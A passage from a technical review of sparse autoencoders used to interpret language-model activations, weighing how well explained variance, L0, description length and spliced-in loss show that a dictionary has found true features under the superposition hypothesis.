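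With unequal frequencies, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Explained variance did not reflect this roughly fivefold difference in recovery.

Part of the explanation is that explained variance weights each feature by how often it is active, while recovery counts every feature equally. The distribution of probabilities implies that the most frequent 8% of the features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarer half for less than 1%. Learning every feature in the rarer half would therefore add almost nothing to an SAE's explained variance. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that the SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features.

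Frequency can't explain the failures in the version where all features are equally probable. There, the three failing SAEs found directions other than the true features that still reconstruct the data tolerably well. Such directions are plentiful. By a rough calculation, the nearest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given activation, so it accounts for about 12% of the activation's squared length. With twenty latents to choose for each input, even a poor dictionary can account for much of the activation.

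Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also call this advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because on a language model's activations their random baselines came about as close to TopK as to the other designs. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because nobody can measure whether TopK recovers more of the true features in real activations. The comparison shows only that the usual scores don't separate TopK from the baselines there.

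Features in a language model aren't independent, so the team repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench*, whose synthetic features are correlated. Recovery here is the MMCS, and k is the average number of active latents.

| SAE | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.64 | 95% | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 84% | 0.44 | 89% | 0.50 |
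| BatchTopK | 80% | 0.32 | 89% | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 77% | 0.31 | 84% | 0.38 |

The team reads the table as confirmation that recovery can be low even when explained variance is high. TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 explain almost the same share of the variance, but their recovery scores are 0.64 and 0.49. At either value of k, though, the SAEs that explain more variance also recover the features better, apart from a near-tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. On these data, explained variance is a reasonable guide to which of several SAEs with the same L0 is best, but it is poor at showing whether any of them has found the features.

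All these data contain superposition by construction, so when an SAE fails to recover the features, the fault must lie in its training or design, and the failure is not evidence against the superposition hypothesis. Explaining 71% of the variance does not show that an SAE has found the features, because SAEs that missed more than 90% of them reached that figure.

The experiment lacks a control. To learn how strongly a given score favours superposition, someone would have to train the same SAEs on comparable data with no more features than dimensions, and see how much variance they explain.

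### Right directions with the wrong strengths

Recovery measures only directions, so a dictionary could contain every true feature and still mark the wrong ones as active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, which requires the latents' activations to equal the strengths of the true features.

One of their examples has three features in two dimensions. Feature 1 has a dimension to itself, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. Suppose their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is then

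h = (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2)

For this input, an SAE whose directions exactly match the true ones computes feature values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2 has fallen from 1 to 0.2, and feature 3 from 0.8 to 0. Multiplying the computed values by their directions and adding the results still gives (0.5, 0.2), so the reconstruction error is zero. The recovery of directions is also perfect, but the squared error in the feature values is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28.

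The activation doesn't contain the lost information, so no method could recover it from that activation alone. Superposition itself causes this loss, and reconstruction error doesn't measure it. Cui and colleagues derive a formula for the gap between the two errors. The gap depends on how strongly the feature directions overlap and how far the latents' values are from the true ones. It disappears if features are so rare that hardly any two are active together. They show that in that limit, an SAE with as many latents as there are features has a unique best solution, the true one.

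The proof ignores any sparsity penalty, and this omission matters when the features are not extremely sparse. Four latents, pointing both ways along each of two axes, can reconstruct every point in a plane exactly, whatever the true features are. The result is best read as showing that minimising reconstruction error leads to the true features when they are extremely sparse. Otherwise, something else has to rule out the alternatives.

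### The error that remains in language models

In a language model, researchers can still study what the SAE leaves out. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the error falls as a power of the number of latents M, towards a floor:

error(M) ≈ aM⁻ᵇ + c

A positive c means that no dictionary of the same kind would reach zero error, however wide. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark, starts from this minimum error and studies published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, all released in 2024.

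For each activation h, they computed the error vector h − ĥ, then fitted the linear map that best predicts this vector from h. If an SAE ignored a subspace completely, the error would be the part of h in that subspace, and a linear map could predict it exactly. If the errors had no such pattern, the map would fail.

The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the layer and the SAE, and typically about half. Linear probes predicted the squared length of the error more easily, capturing 70 to 95% of its variance. The SAEs made reconstructions about 10% too short, which by itself would leave an error proportional to h. But this was not the main reason the error was predictable, because the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with h.

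Engels and colleagues then split the error into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. Wider SAEs had a smaller linear part. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a given L0 across widths spanning several orders of magnitude. In other layers it shrank a little as the SAEs got wider, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. Wider and narrower SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

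If the trend in the middle layers continues, wider SAEs will still fail to explain a fixed share of the variance. The fitted curve levels off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would remain as well. Both statements are extrapolations beyond the SAEs studied.

### Rare features

On the most optimistic reading, the SAE has simply not learned all the features yet. The linearly predictable part of the error fits this reading well. If a dictionary lacks a feature that is nearly perpendicular to the rest, that feature's contribution stays in the error, and a linear map can predict it.

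O'Neill and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model can list all the London boroughs, but a dictionary of 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. If a general dictionary is too small to include rare medical features, a dictionary of the same size trained only on medical text should include them. To test this, O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical text alone.

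The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than the general ones. They left less linear error, and a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. We would expect this if the linear error came largely from rare features. But we would expect the same from any compression method applied to a narrower range of data, especially since the medical examples shared a uniform layout. The result therefore supports the rare-feature explanation but does little to rule out others.

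In the synthetic data with unequal frequencies, the most frequent 43% of the features account for more than 98% of all feature activity. TopK recovered about 43% of the features, mostly the frequent ones, and still left 29% of the variance unexplained. The missing features, which were mostly rare, can account for only a small part of that error. The rest must come from slightly wrong directions, or from choosing the wrong latents and strengths for directions that were right.

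### A weak encoder

An SAE's encoder applies one linear map and one cut-off, which may be too crude to pick the right latents when features overlap. This can cause nonlinear error. With the three features at 120 degrees, the true dictionary made no error on feature 1 or feature 2 alone, but lost half of the activation when both were active. This error is nonlinear, because a linear map that is zero for each of two inputs is also zero for their sum. Nonlinear error therefore doesn't imply that the network's features are something other than sparse directions.

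In this example, a better encoder removes the error, because weights of 1 on the two active directions reconstruct the activation exactly. Engels and colleagues tried a better encoder on the Gemma SAEs. They kept each dictionary and the number of active latents per input fixed, but chose the latents with gradient pursuit, a stepwise search more powerful than the SAE's own encoder. The unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed.

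The encoder is therefore unlikely to cause most of the nonlinear error, at least with those dictionaries. It can't be ruled out completely, because training had shaped the dictionaries to suit the weak encoder, and a dictionary trained with a stronger one might look different. Gradient pursuit is also greedy, so it can miss the best combination of latents.

### Structure that is not sparse and linear

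The remaining possibility is that part of each activation is not a sum of a few fixed directions. Gao and colleagues suggested a component with denser structure, such as Gaussian noise. Circular representations of the days of the week would be another candidate, if they are real exceptions to additivity.

Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part, to see whether the nonlinear part looked like undiscovered features. The error came from an SAE for which the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part. A language model's descriptions of the latents were also about 5 percentage points less accurate for the nonlinear part's SAE.

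A second test used a linear probe to predict a vector's squared length. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each with a roughly fixed strength when active, its squared length is roughly the sum of a fixed amount for each active feature. A linear probe that can detect the features can therefore predict the squared length too. The probe worked almost perfectly for the whole activation, which Engels and colleagues found reassuring for the linear picture, but notably less well for the nonlinear part of the error. They concluded that this part probably isn't a sparse sum of linear features.

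The evidence points in that direction, but the 5-point gap is modest, and both SAEs leave more than half of the variance unexplained. The linear part of the error is also ambiguous, because it could come from missing rare features or from a subspace in which many directions are active on every input. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small dense channel to absorb such subspaces.

A dense component would count against the claim that the whole activation is sparse, but not against excess, since the rest of the activation could still hold more sparse features than there are dimensions. The nonlinear part also appeared smaller at higher values of L0, which the researcher chooses, so some of the floor may reflect how few latents the SAE could use. If 100 features are active on an input and the SAE can use only 60 latents, even a dictionary that contains all 100 must leave something out.

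## L0 and the trade-off between sparsity and error

An SAE that is allowed to use more latents per input usually reconstructs its inputs better, so reconstruction error is hard to interpret without L0, the average number of latents active on an input. People often take low error at a low L0 as a sign that the dictionary has found the sparse features that the superposition hypothesis describes.

### Counting latents and penalising them

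L0 counts the active latents, regardless of how strongly each one is active. If three latents have activations of 3, 0.1 and 0, then L0 is 2 and the L1 sum is 3.1. Halving every activation cuts the L1 sum to 1.55 but leaves L0 at 2.

Training can't reduce L0 in small steps, because a small change in an activation rarely changes the number of nonzero activations. The original SAEs penalise the L1 sum instead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this penalty as an easier substitute for minimising L0 directly, an NP-hard problem. TopK SAEs don't need the penalty because they fix L0 themselves.

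An L1 penalty doesn't guarantee a low L0. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs with 256 latents on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. In one series, where an average input had about six active features, raising the penalty a hundredfold increased L0 (the average number of active latents) from about 80 to about 122, while the latents' activations shrank. Plascencia counts a latent as active if its activation is above 10⁻⁸, so a higher cut-off might give a lower L0.

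Researchers usually control L0 through k or the sparsity penalty, so the error that remains at a given L0 is more informative than L0 itself.

### Comparing dictionaries at equal L0

To compare two SAE designs, researchers train each at several values of L0 and plot error against L0. Error normally falls as L0 rises. In the extreme case, a dictionary could use the activation's own entries as latents, which would give no error and an L0 close to the number of dimensions. Comparing an SAE at L0 = 20 with another at L0 = 200 would mostly show the effect of the extra active latents, so a design counts as better if it has lower error at the same L0.

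Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs across L0 values from 20 to 200 for this reason. When they measured loss recovered instead of error, they found clear differences between designs below an L0 of 100, where BatchTopK did best and ReLU worst. Between 100 and 500, most designs performed about equally well. They call the trade-off curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging SAEs.

Other results also suggest that better reconstruction does not guarantee a better dictionary. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), TopK explained more variance than a rival design at every L0 tested, but some of its latents pointed in almost the same direction. On the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*, SAEs that select latents by matching pursuit, a step-by-step search, reconstructed best, but Matryoshka SAEs scored best on measures of quality.

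Treating a good position on the curve as support for superposition assumes that a dictionary that needs fewer active latents is closer to the true features. Plascencia's series contains a counterexample. Reconstruction was nearly perfect with both about 80 and about 115 active latents, but the median feature's cosine similarity with its nearest latent was 0.47 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

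### When the true features lose

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested the assumption more directly in *Sparse but Wrong*. They generated activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features and an average of 11 active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly.

They then trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with a dictionary made of the true features, also limited to 5 active latents. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary, so anyone choosing between them by the curve of error against sparsity would reject the correct one. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs also did better than the true dictionary, explaining more than twice as much variance, although their latents hardly resembled the features.

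For example, suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1, an SAE may use only one latent per input, and half of the inputs containing feature 1 also contain feature 2. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 has no error when feature 1 is alone and a squared error of 1 when both are present, so its average error is 0.5. If the latent tilts 32 degrees towards feature 2, the average falls to about 0.19. The tilted latent therefore reconstructs these inputs better, even though it matches feature 1 less closely.

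Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this tilt in a smaller model with five features, an average of two active at a time. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE found all five. They started another SAE from the true dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for the other four features each took on a small component of the feature they were correlated with.

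When two features were negatively correlated, the latent for one instead included a negative amount of the other. This probably helps reconstruction because the SAE's constant adds a little of every feature on every input, and a latent can subtract the features that rarely occur with its own. One suggested example is a language model's latent for French poetry, which might contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter. Most pairs of topics in a large body of text rarely occur together, so this mixing could affect almost every latent.

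These toy models have fewer features than dimensions, so the mixing doesn't depend on superposition. The good score doesn't depend on it either, since an SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature of a system with no superposition.

### Looking for the right L0

When L0 is above the true value, an SAE has spare latents and can reconstruct the same activation in several ways, so minimising error no longer selects the true one. At an L0 of 18, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAE mixed some features but still had many correct latents, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

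Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but one proposed method estimates it from the dictionary. The method projects each activation onto every decoder column, including the columns of inactive latents. If each latent stands for one feature, most of these projections should be near zero, because most features are absent from any given input, whereas more will be large if the latents mix many features. The method then sorts the projections from a batch and takes the value at a chosen rank, well below the latents that should be active. On the toy data, both this value and a simpler measure, the average overlap between pairs of decoder columns, were lowest at an L0 of 11.

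JumpReLU's L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalties. This resembles the visible change in the curves that Smith hoped to see if a definite set of features existed, but it appeared only in data built to contain such a set.

Both measures of overlap suit the toy data especially well, because its features are perpendicular and a correct dictionary has no overlap. Under superposition, true features overlap, as the three directions at 120 degrees did, so the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one.

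Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the method to two small models from 2024, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using SAEs with 32,768 latents. As L0 fell below about 200, the projection value rose sharply. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a sparse probing benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Most public SAEs listed on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100, which the researchers consider too low.

The agreement with sparse probing is useful evidence, because the two measures could have given different L0 values. The L0 is still only a rough guide. In one Gemma layer, the projection measure was lowest at an L0 well above the bend, in a long, flat stretch of the curve. In another layer, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others at the same time.

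The best L0 depends on the measure. On the same Gemma model, Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between their tests. Lower values often made latents easier for people to interpret, while some tests of whether an SAE separates concepts gave better results at values above 400. Even a correct L0 doesn't guarantee recovery, as three of the four designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed.

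### Absorption

Low L0 can also mislead when the error is exactly zero. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes the case where one feature always comes with another. For example, the token "snake" always starts with S.

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "snake", perpendicular and of length one. The activation on "snake" is s + t. The true dictionary has a latent for each direction and uses both, so two latents are active. Suppose the SAE instead learns these two latents:

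- One latent points along s and fires on every word that starts with S, except "snake".
- The other points along s + t and fires on "snake".

The reconstruction is still perfect on every input, but "snake" now needs one latent instead of two. The latent for "snake" has absorbed the "starts with S" feature, so the latent for "starts with S" no longer fires on "snake", an exception that would be hard to guess from its usual examples. The "starts with S" latent still has the correct direction, but the "snake" latent is 45 degrees away from t, a cosine similarity of 0.71, so t would fail the 0.8 threshold for recovery.

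The L1 penalty leads training towards this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider dictionaries in which a share δ of s has moved into the second latent. On "snake", the first latent then has activation 1 − δ, and the second contributes t + δs:

(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

The error is zero for every δ from 0 to 1, but the penalty falls as δ grows, so the loss favours a larger δ. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) proves the same preference for decoder columns of fixed length, where the L1 sum on "snake" falls from 2 to √2. The paper also shows that TopK favours full absorption, because it frees a latent to reconstruct something else.

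Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on a toy model with four perpendicular features. The SAE learned all four when they occurred independently, but it showed absorption, as predicted, when one feature could occur only with another. The team then looked for absorption in language models, using the first letters of words because the correct answers are known.

One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a latent that fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped only slightly with the direction a linear probe had found for "starts with S", but this latent was about five times as active as the usual one, so it supplied a similar amount of the probe's direction. Removing the "short" latent's contribution strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing only the part outside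 the probe's direction had no significant effect.

In this last test, the effect on spelling came from the component that "short" shares with other words starting with S. This is evidence against the objection that the network might store "short" as a single feature that includes its spelling, in which case the SAE would be right to use one latent. At least for this word, the result favours a shared feature that the SAE has divided up.

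Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, as the argument predicts. Their test detects absorption only when one absorbing latent has a much larger effect than any other, so it probably misses cases where several latents share the feature.

Plascencia's experiment limits how far the argument extends. The synthetic data included pairs in which one feature never occurred without the other. In theory, the loss is lowest when an SAE merges such a pair into one latent. In 200 training runs under the main protocol, no SAE contained a merged latent or recovered all the features. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method gave the same result. Most latents were far from any true feature, and the share of latents the SAEs used was 10 to 28 times the true share of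 active features. Plascencia's strict definition of a merge could miss partial absorption, but the result still shows that training need not reach the lowest-loss solution and that an SAE can avoid absorption without finding the true features.

Jin and colleagues try to remove the incentive by adding a penalty, applied across a whole batch of inputs, for dividing one feature between latents with similar directions. They report less absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. Their theoretical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88% of the absorbing pairs they checked.

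### Both axes in one number

The curve does not determine which of its points is best. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose choosing by description length, the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone else. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then the active latents for each token. The best SAE is then the one with the shortest message among those whose error is within a fixed tolerance.

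For each active latent, the sender has to say which latent it is and how strongly it is active. With D latents and B bits for each strength, the cost per token is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

A lower L0 shortens the message, but keeping the error the same usually requires a larger dictionary, so identifying each latent takes more bits. For a GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength, the message takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the activation's 768 entries directly.

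Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens and an L0 of 1. They give its message length as 13,993 bits, but this is the product of the two terms in the bracket. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE's message is still shorter, though by much less, and it leaves out 7% of the variance while the other two codes lose nothing.

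The formula also omits the bits needed to store the dictionary, on the grounds that it is stored only once and so adds a negligible amount for a large dataset. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size, but not for one that memorises the data. If the dictionary stores a billion activations, identifying the right one takes only about 30 bits, but storing it takes another 5,376, which makes memorising a bad strategy.

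Ayonrinde and colleagues compared description lengths on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using SAEs that all had about the same error. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and wide ones with a low L0 learned shapes close to whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description length was between these extremes and learned strokes that several digits share. They also cite synthetic experiments by Anthropic in which a related measure dipped at the correct number of features. Researchers can therefore use description length to reject a dictionary for being too sparse, which they can't do with the curve of sparsity against error.

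It also discourages some unnecessary latents. Suppose two on/off features, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE can use one latent for each, or add a third for "A and B together" and reserve the first two for A alone and B alone. The third latent always lowers L0 if the features ever coincide. Its effect on description length depends on how often they do:

| Inputs with both A and B | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
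|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the shortest description uses the two true features. In the second row, it uses three latents, although the data contain only two features. Counting the latents in that description would overstate the number of features, as in Smith's example of coloured shapes.

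Absorption causes a similar difficulty. In an invented example, 8% of tokens start with S and 1% are "snake". Coding each latent separately takes 0.483 bits per token with the true features and 0.447 with absorption, so the wrong dictionary again has the shorter description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a code that sends the specific feature only when the general one is present. Under that code, the true features take 0.446 bits, just below the absorbing dictionary, so the ranking depends on the code as well as the data.

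Researchers also have to choose the error tolerance and the precision of the strengths. Ayonrinde and colleagues don't claim that the shortest description contains the true features. Anthropic had earlier tried a similar measure, total information, but it generally didn't match the team's sense of which latents were interpretable.

Unlike a width chosen in advance, description length could provide evidence against a network having more features than dimensions, because the shortest description might use fewer latents than there are dimensions. But a short description from a wide dictionary doesn't necessarily show how a network stores features. The MNIST SAEs found a compact description of digit images in terms of reusable parts, even though there was no network to interpret. Text also has regularities, and a short description of a language model's activations may partly reflect those.

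## The network's loss with the reconstruction inserted

A dictionary can reconstruct almost all the variance of an activation and still leave out the small part that the rest of the network depends on. Researchers therefore also run the network with the reconstruction in place of the activation and measure how much its predictions change. This measurement captures how the reconstruction affects later layers, which reconstruction error and L0 don't measure.

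### Swapping in the reconstruction

The procedure, known as splicing, has four steps:

1. Run the network on a text and record the activation h of every token at one layer.
2. Use the SAE to compute the reconstruction ĥ of each activation.
3. Run the network again on the same text with ĥ in place of h, leaving the later layers unchanged.
4. Compare the predictions from the two runs.

The comparison usually uses cross-entropy loss. For each token, this is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over many tokens, the rise in loss is

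ΔCE = CE(spliced) − CE(original)

KL divergence compares the whole set of predicted probabilities instead. If the untouched network gives token i the probability pᵢ and the spliced network gives it qᵢ, then

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the untouched network gives three possible tokens 50%, 40% and 10%, the spliced network gives them 50%, 10% and 40%, and the first token is the one that comes next. The loss is the same in both runs, but the KL divergence is 0.42 because the probabilities of the other two tokens have swapped.

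Explained variance and the loss with the reconstruction inserted can rank two dictionaries in opposite orders. Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, with a value of √99 or −√99 along the first and 1 or −1 along the second, where the signs are independent and equally likely. The first direction then accounts for 99% of the variance and the second for 1%. Suppose also that the network uses only the second direction, which determines which of two tokens comes next. A dictionary that keeps only the first direction explains 99% of the variance, but the network then gives each token probability 1/2, and its loss rises from 0 to ln 2, about 0.69. A dictionary that keeps only the second direction explains 1% of the variance and leaves the loss at 0.

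In trained SAEs the two measures usually agree much more closely than this. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, varied dictionary size at a fixed L0 and found that both ΔCE and KL followed reconstruction error along a smooth power law. Within such a family, splicing adds little information beyond the reconstruction error. The measures agree less when the design or L0 varies. At the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs damaged GPT-2's predictions less than other designs did. In the Qwen3 dictionaries that He and colleagues trained, raising L0 had only a limited effect on explained variance but generally improved the spliced-in loss.

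### What counts as zero

A rise of 0.3 in the loss is hard to interpret by itself, so many papers rescale it:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) ÷ (ablated loss − original loss)

The ablated loss is the loss when the activation carries no information about the input, and the score depends heavily on how that information is removed. Suppose a network has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.3 with the reconstruction inserted. If setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 12.0, the SAE recovers 8.7 ÷ 9.0, or 96.7%, of the loss. If replacing the activation with its average gives a loss of 6.0, the same SAE recovers 2.7 ÷ 3.0, or 90%, which leaves three times as large a share unrecovered.

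Zero ablation is an especially generous baseline in the residual stream, because it deletes everything the earlier layers have computed. Later layers never received such an input in training, so the network can do worse than uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.8, which is lower than the 12.0 in the example.

In the best-known real case, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and spliced it into a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zero-ablation formula, but the spliced network's loss only matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

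The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.04. Then a rise from 3.0 to 3.3 gives the network the same loss as one trained with about 9% of the compute, even though the SAE recovers 96.7% against zero ablation. Small differences near the top of the loss-recovered scale can therefore represent most of what the network gained from training.

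Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, objects that the compute comparison can't be calculated from the SAE alone, because it also requires the losses of smaller language models. The comparison also transfers poorly between parts of a network. Splicing into an attention layer barely affects the loss, while splicing into the residual stream affects it a great deal, so an attention SAE would look good on this scale even if it were a poor dictionary. Conmy has a low opinion of zero ablation too. He and his co-authors used it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and because a mean-ablation baseline requires saying where the mean comes from. They decided to publish the raw losses so that readers could scale them as they wished.

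Raw losses also prevent a mistake when comparing layers. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained an ordinary TopK SAE at each of the 16 layers of a small Llama model. Four of the layers, numbered from zero, show how the raw and rescaled measures can differ:

| Layer | Rise in loss | Loss recovered (zero ablation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 98.7% |
| 2 | 0.075 | 98.3% |
| 9 | 0.108 | 98.3% |
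| 15 | 0.389 | 94.5% |

The SAE at layer 1 damages the network's predictions more than the one at layer 2, yet it has the higher score because zeroing layer 1 does more harm than zeroing layer 2. The SAEs at layers 2 and 9 have the same score, although the rise in loss is 44% larger at layer 9. At the last layer, the loss rises by 0.389, more than in the invented example, yet this still counts as 94.5% recovered.

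Papers still report this loss in different ways. He and colleagues report the change in loss alongside explained variance for their open dictionaries. They found that SAEs on attention outputs generally preserved performance less well than those on the residual stream, whereas one would expect the opposite if attention layers always mattered little to the loss. In the residual stream, performance was preserved well in the first two layers, worsened markedly in layers 2 to 4 and then gradually improved. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still rescales the loss by zero ablation. It does the same for KL, dividing the KL divergence of the spliced network by that of the ablated one and subtracting the result from one. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) divides the rise in loss by the original loss, which gives 90% in the invented example. These percentages are not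 comparable, even when they have similar names.

### How the score bears on superposition

The superposition hypothesis predicts a low spliced-in loss if training finds the features that the network uses and those features together carry nearly everything that later layers need. Sparse sums of fixed directions could have captured most of each activation but missed the part that later layers use. The network's predictions would then have become much worse, as they do in the example with 99% of the variance. A good score is therefore evidence for additivity and sparsity, and stronger evidence than explained variance alone, because it depends on the part of the activation that matters to the output. Like a low reconstruction error, it is little evidence for excess, since a network with fewer features than dimensions could get the same score.

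A more basic limit is that two dictionaries with the same reconstructions get the same score, even if their directions differ. The later layers receive only ĥ, the finished sum, so the spliced-in loss can't depend on how the SAE divided that sum among its latents. For example, the dictionary whose "snake" latent had absorbed "starts with S" would recover 100% of the loss, just as the true dictionary would.

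A good score shows that the reconstruction is sufficient for the network's predictions, not that the network uses the individual latents. To test whether it does, researchers have to change one latent at a time, as Anthropic did with the Arabic latent. The score is also meaningless for a network with random weights, because such a network does no better than guessing with or without the SAE.

### Are the errors worse than random ones?

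An SAE's reconstructions might damage the network's predictions simply because they are some distance from the true activations, or because their errors fall in especially harmful directions. To separate these possibilities, in March 2024 Wes Gurnee compared the SAE's reconstruction with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation.

Gurnee used SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and two million tokens of text. Inserting the reconstruction gave a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as inserting the random vector, depending on the layer, and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. The gap wasn't caused by the SAEs' tendency to make reconstructions too short, since shortening the original activation to the same length without changing its direction gave a KL divergence of almost zero. The gap also persisted when he replaced the activation of a single token, so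 it didn't depend on errors accumulating over many tokens. It was much smaller for SAEs on attention outputs, with ratios between 0.9 and 1.7.

Gurnee called the errors pathological, but he also suggested that his random vectors might be a bad baseline. They were isotropic, so every direction was equally likely, while real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose a network has 1,000 dimensions but its activations occupy only 500 of them, and later layers ignore the rest. An isotropic change then puts half of its squared length in directions that have no effect, while an SAE's error lies almost entirely in the 500 dimensions that do. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change, so the SAE's error would have about twice the KL of the random one without being unusual in any other way. A ratio of 4.5 would require later layers to use only about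 22% of the dimensions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this explanation with a better baseline. They drew two random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between them. Earlier work had moved the activation towards a single random target, which also subtracts part of the original activation. That subtraction turned out to have a large effect of its own.

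The SAE's KL divergence was generally close to that of the matched random change. At layer 6, SAEs with different values of L0 all had nearly the same KL as this baseline. The agreement varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. When they used the difference between two real activations from other texts instead of a random change, the effect was almost the same. Dictionaries trained to preserve the network's output behaved quite differently from the baseline, as one might expect, since their training allows large errors where the output doesn't depend on them.

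If Gurnee's original reading had held up, it would have counted against the dictionaries and possibly against the theory behind them. The SAEs would have been systematically failing on something that affects the network's loss more than its variance suggests. That could be a large set of features active on most inputs, which a sparsity penalty discourages. Such a set would count against sparsity. It could also be something that isn't a direction at all, or it could be what *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* calls "introduced error", meaning error that the SAE itself adds rather than features it hasn't learned. Introduced error would cast doubt only on the training.

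The matched baseline removes most of the evidence for such a failure, at least in GPT-2, but it doesn't make the spliced-in loss evidence for the features. If the activation is a sum of features, the difference between two real activations is a combination of feature directions, so an error made of missing or wrongly weighted features might well behave like the baseline. But so could an error from a method that doesn't model features and only leaves out some of the directions in which activations vary. The comparison also suggests that, for these ordinary SAEs, the damage depends mostly on how large the error is and how activations are spread. If so, a good spliced-in loss adds less evidence beyond a good reconstruction error than it first appears to.

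Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along the directions of single latents that were inactive in the text. Moving along these directions affected the output more than moving along isotropic ones. Latents from some dictionaries had more effect than the matched baseline and latents from others had less, and latents from sparser dictionaries generally had more. These results give some support to the idea that the latents matter to the network, but the effect of an average latent direction isn't clearly different from that of an ordinary direction of variation.

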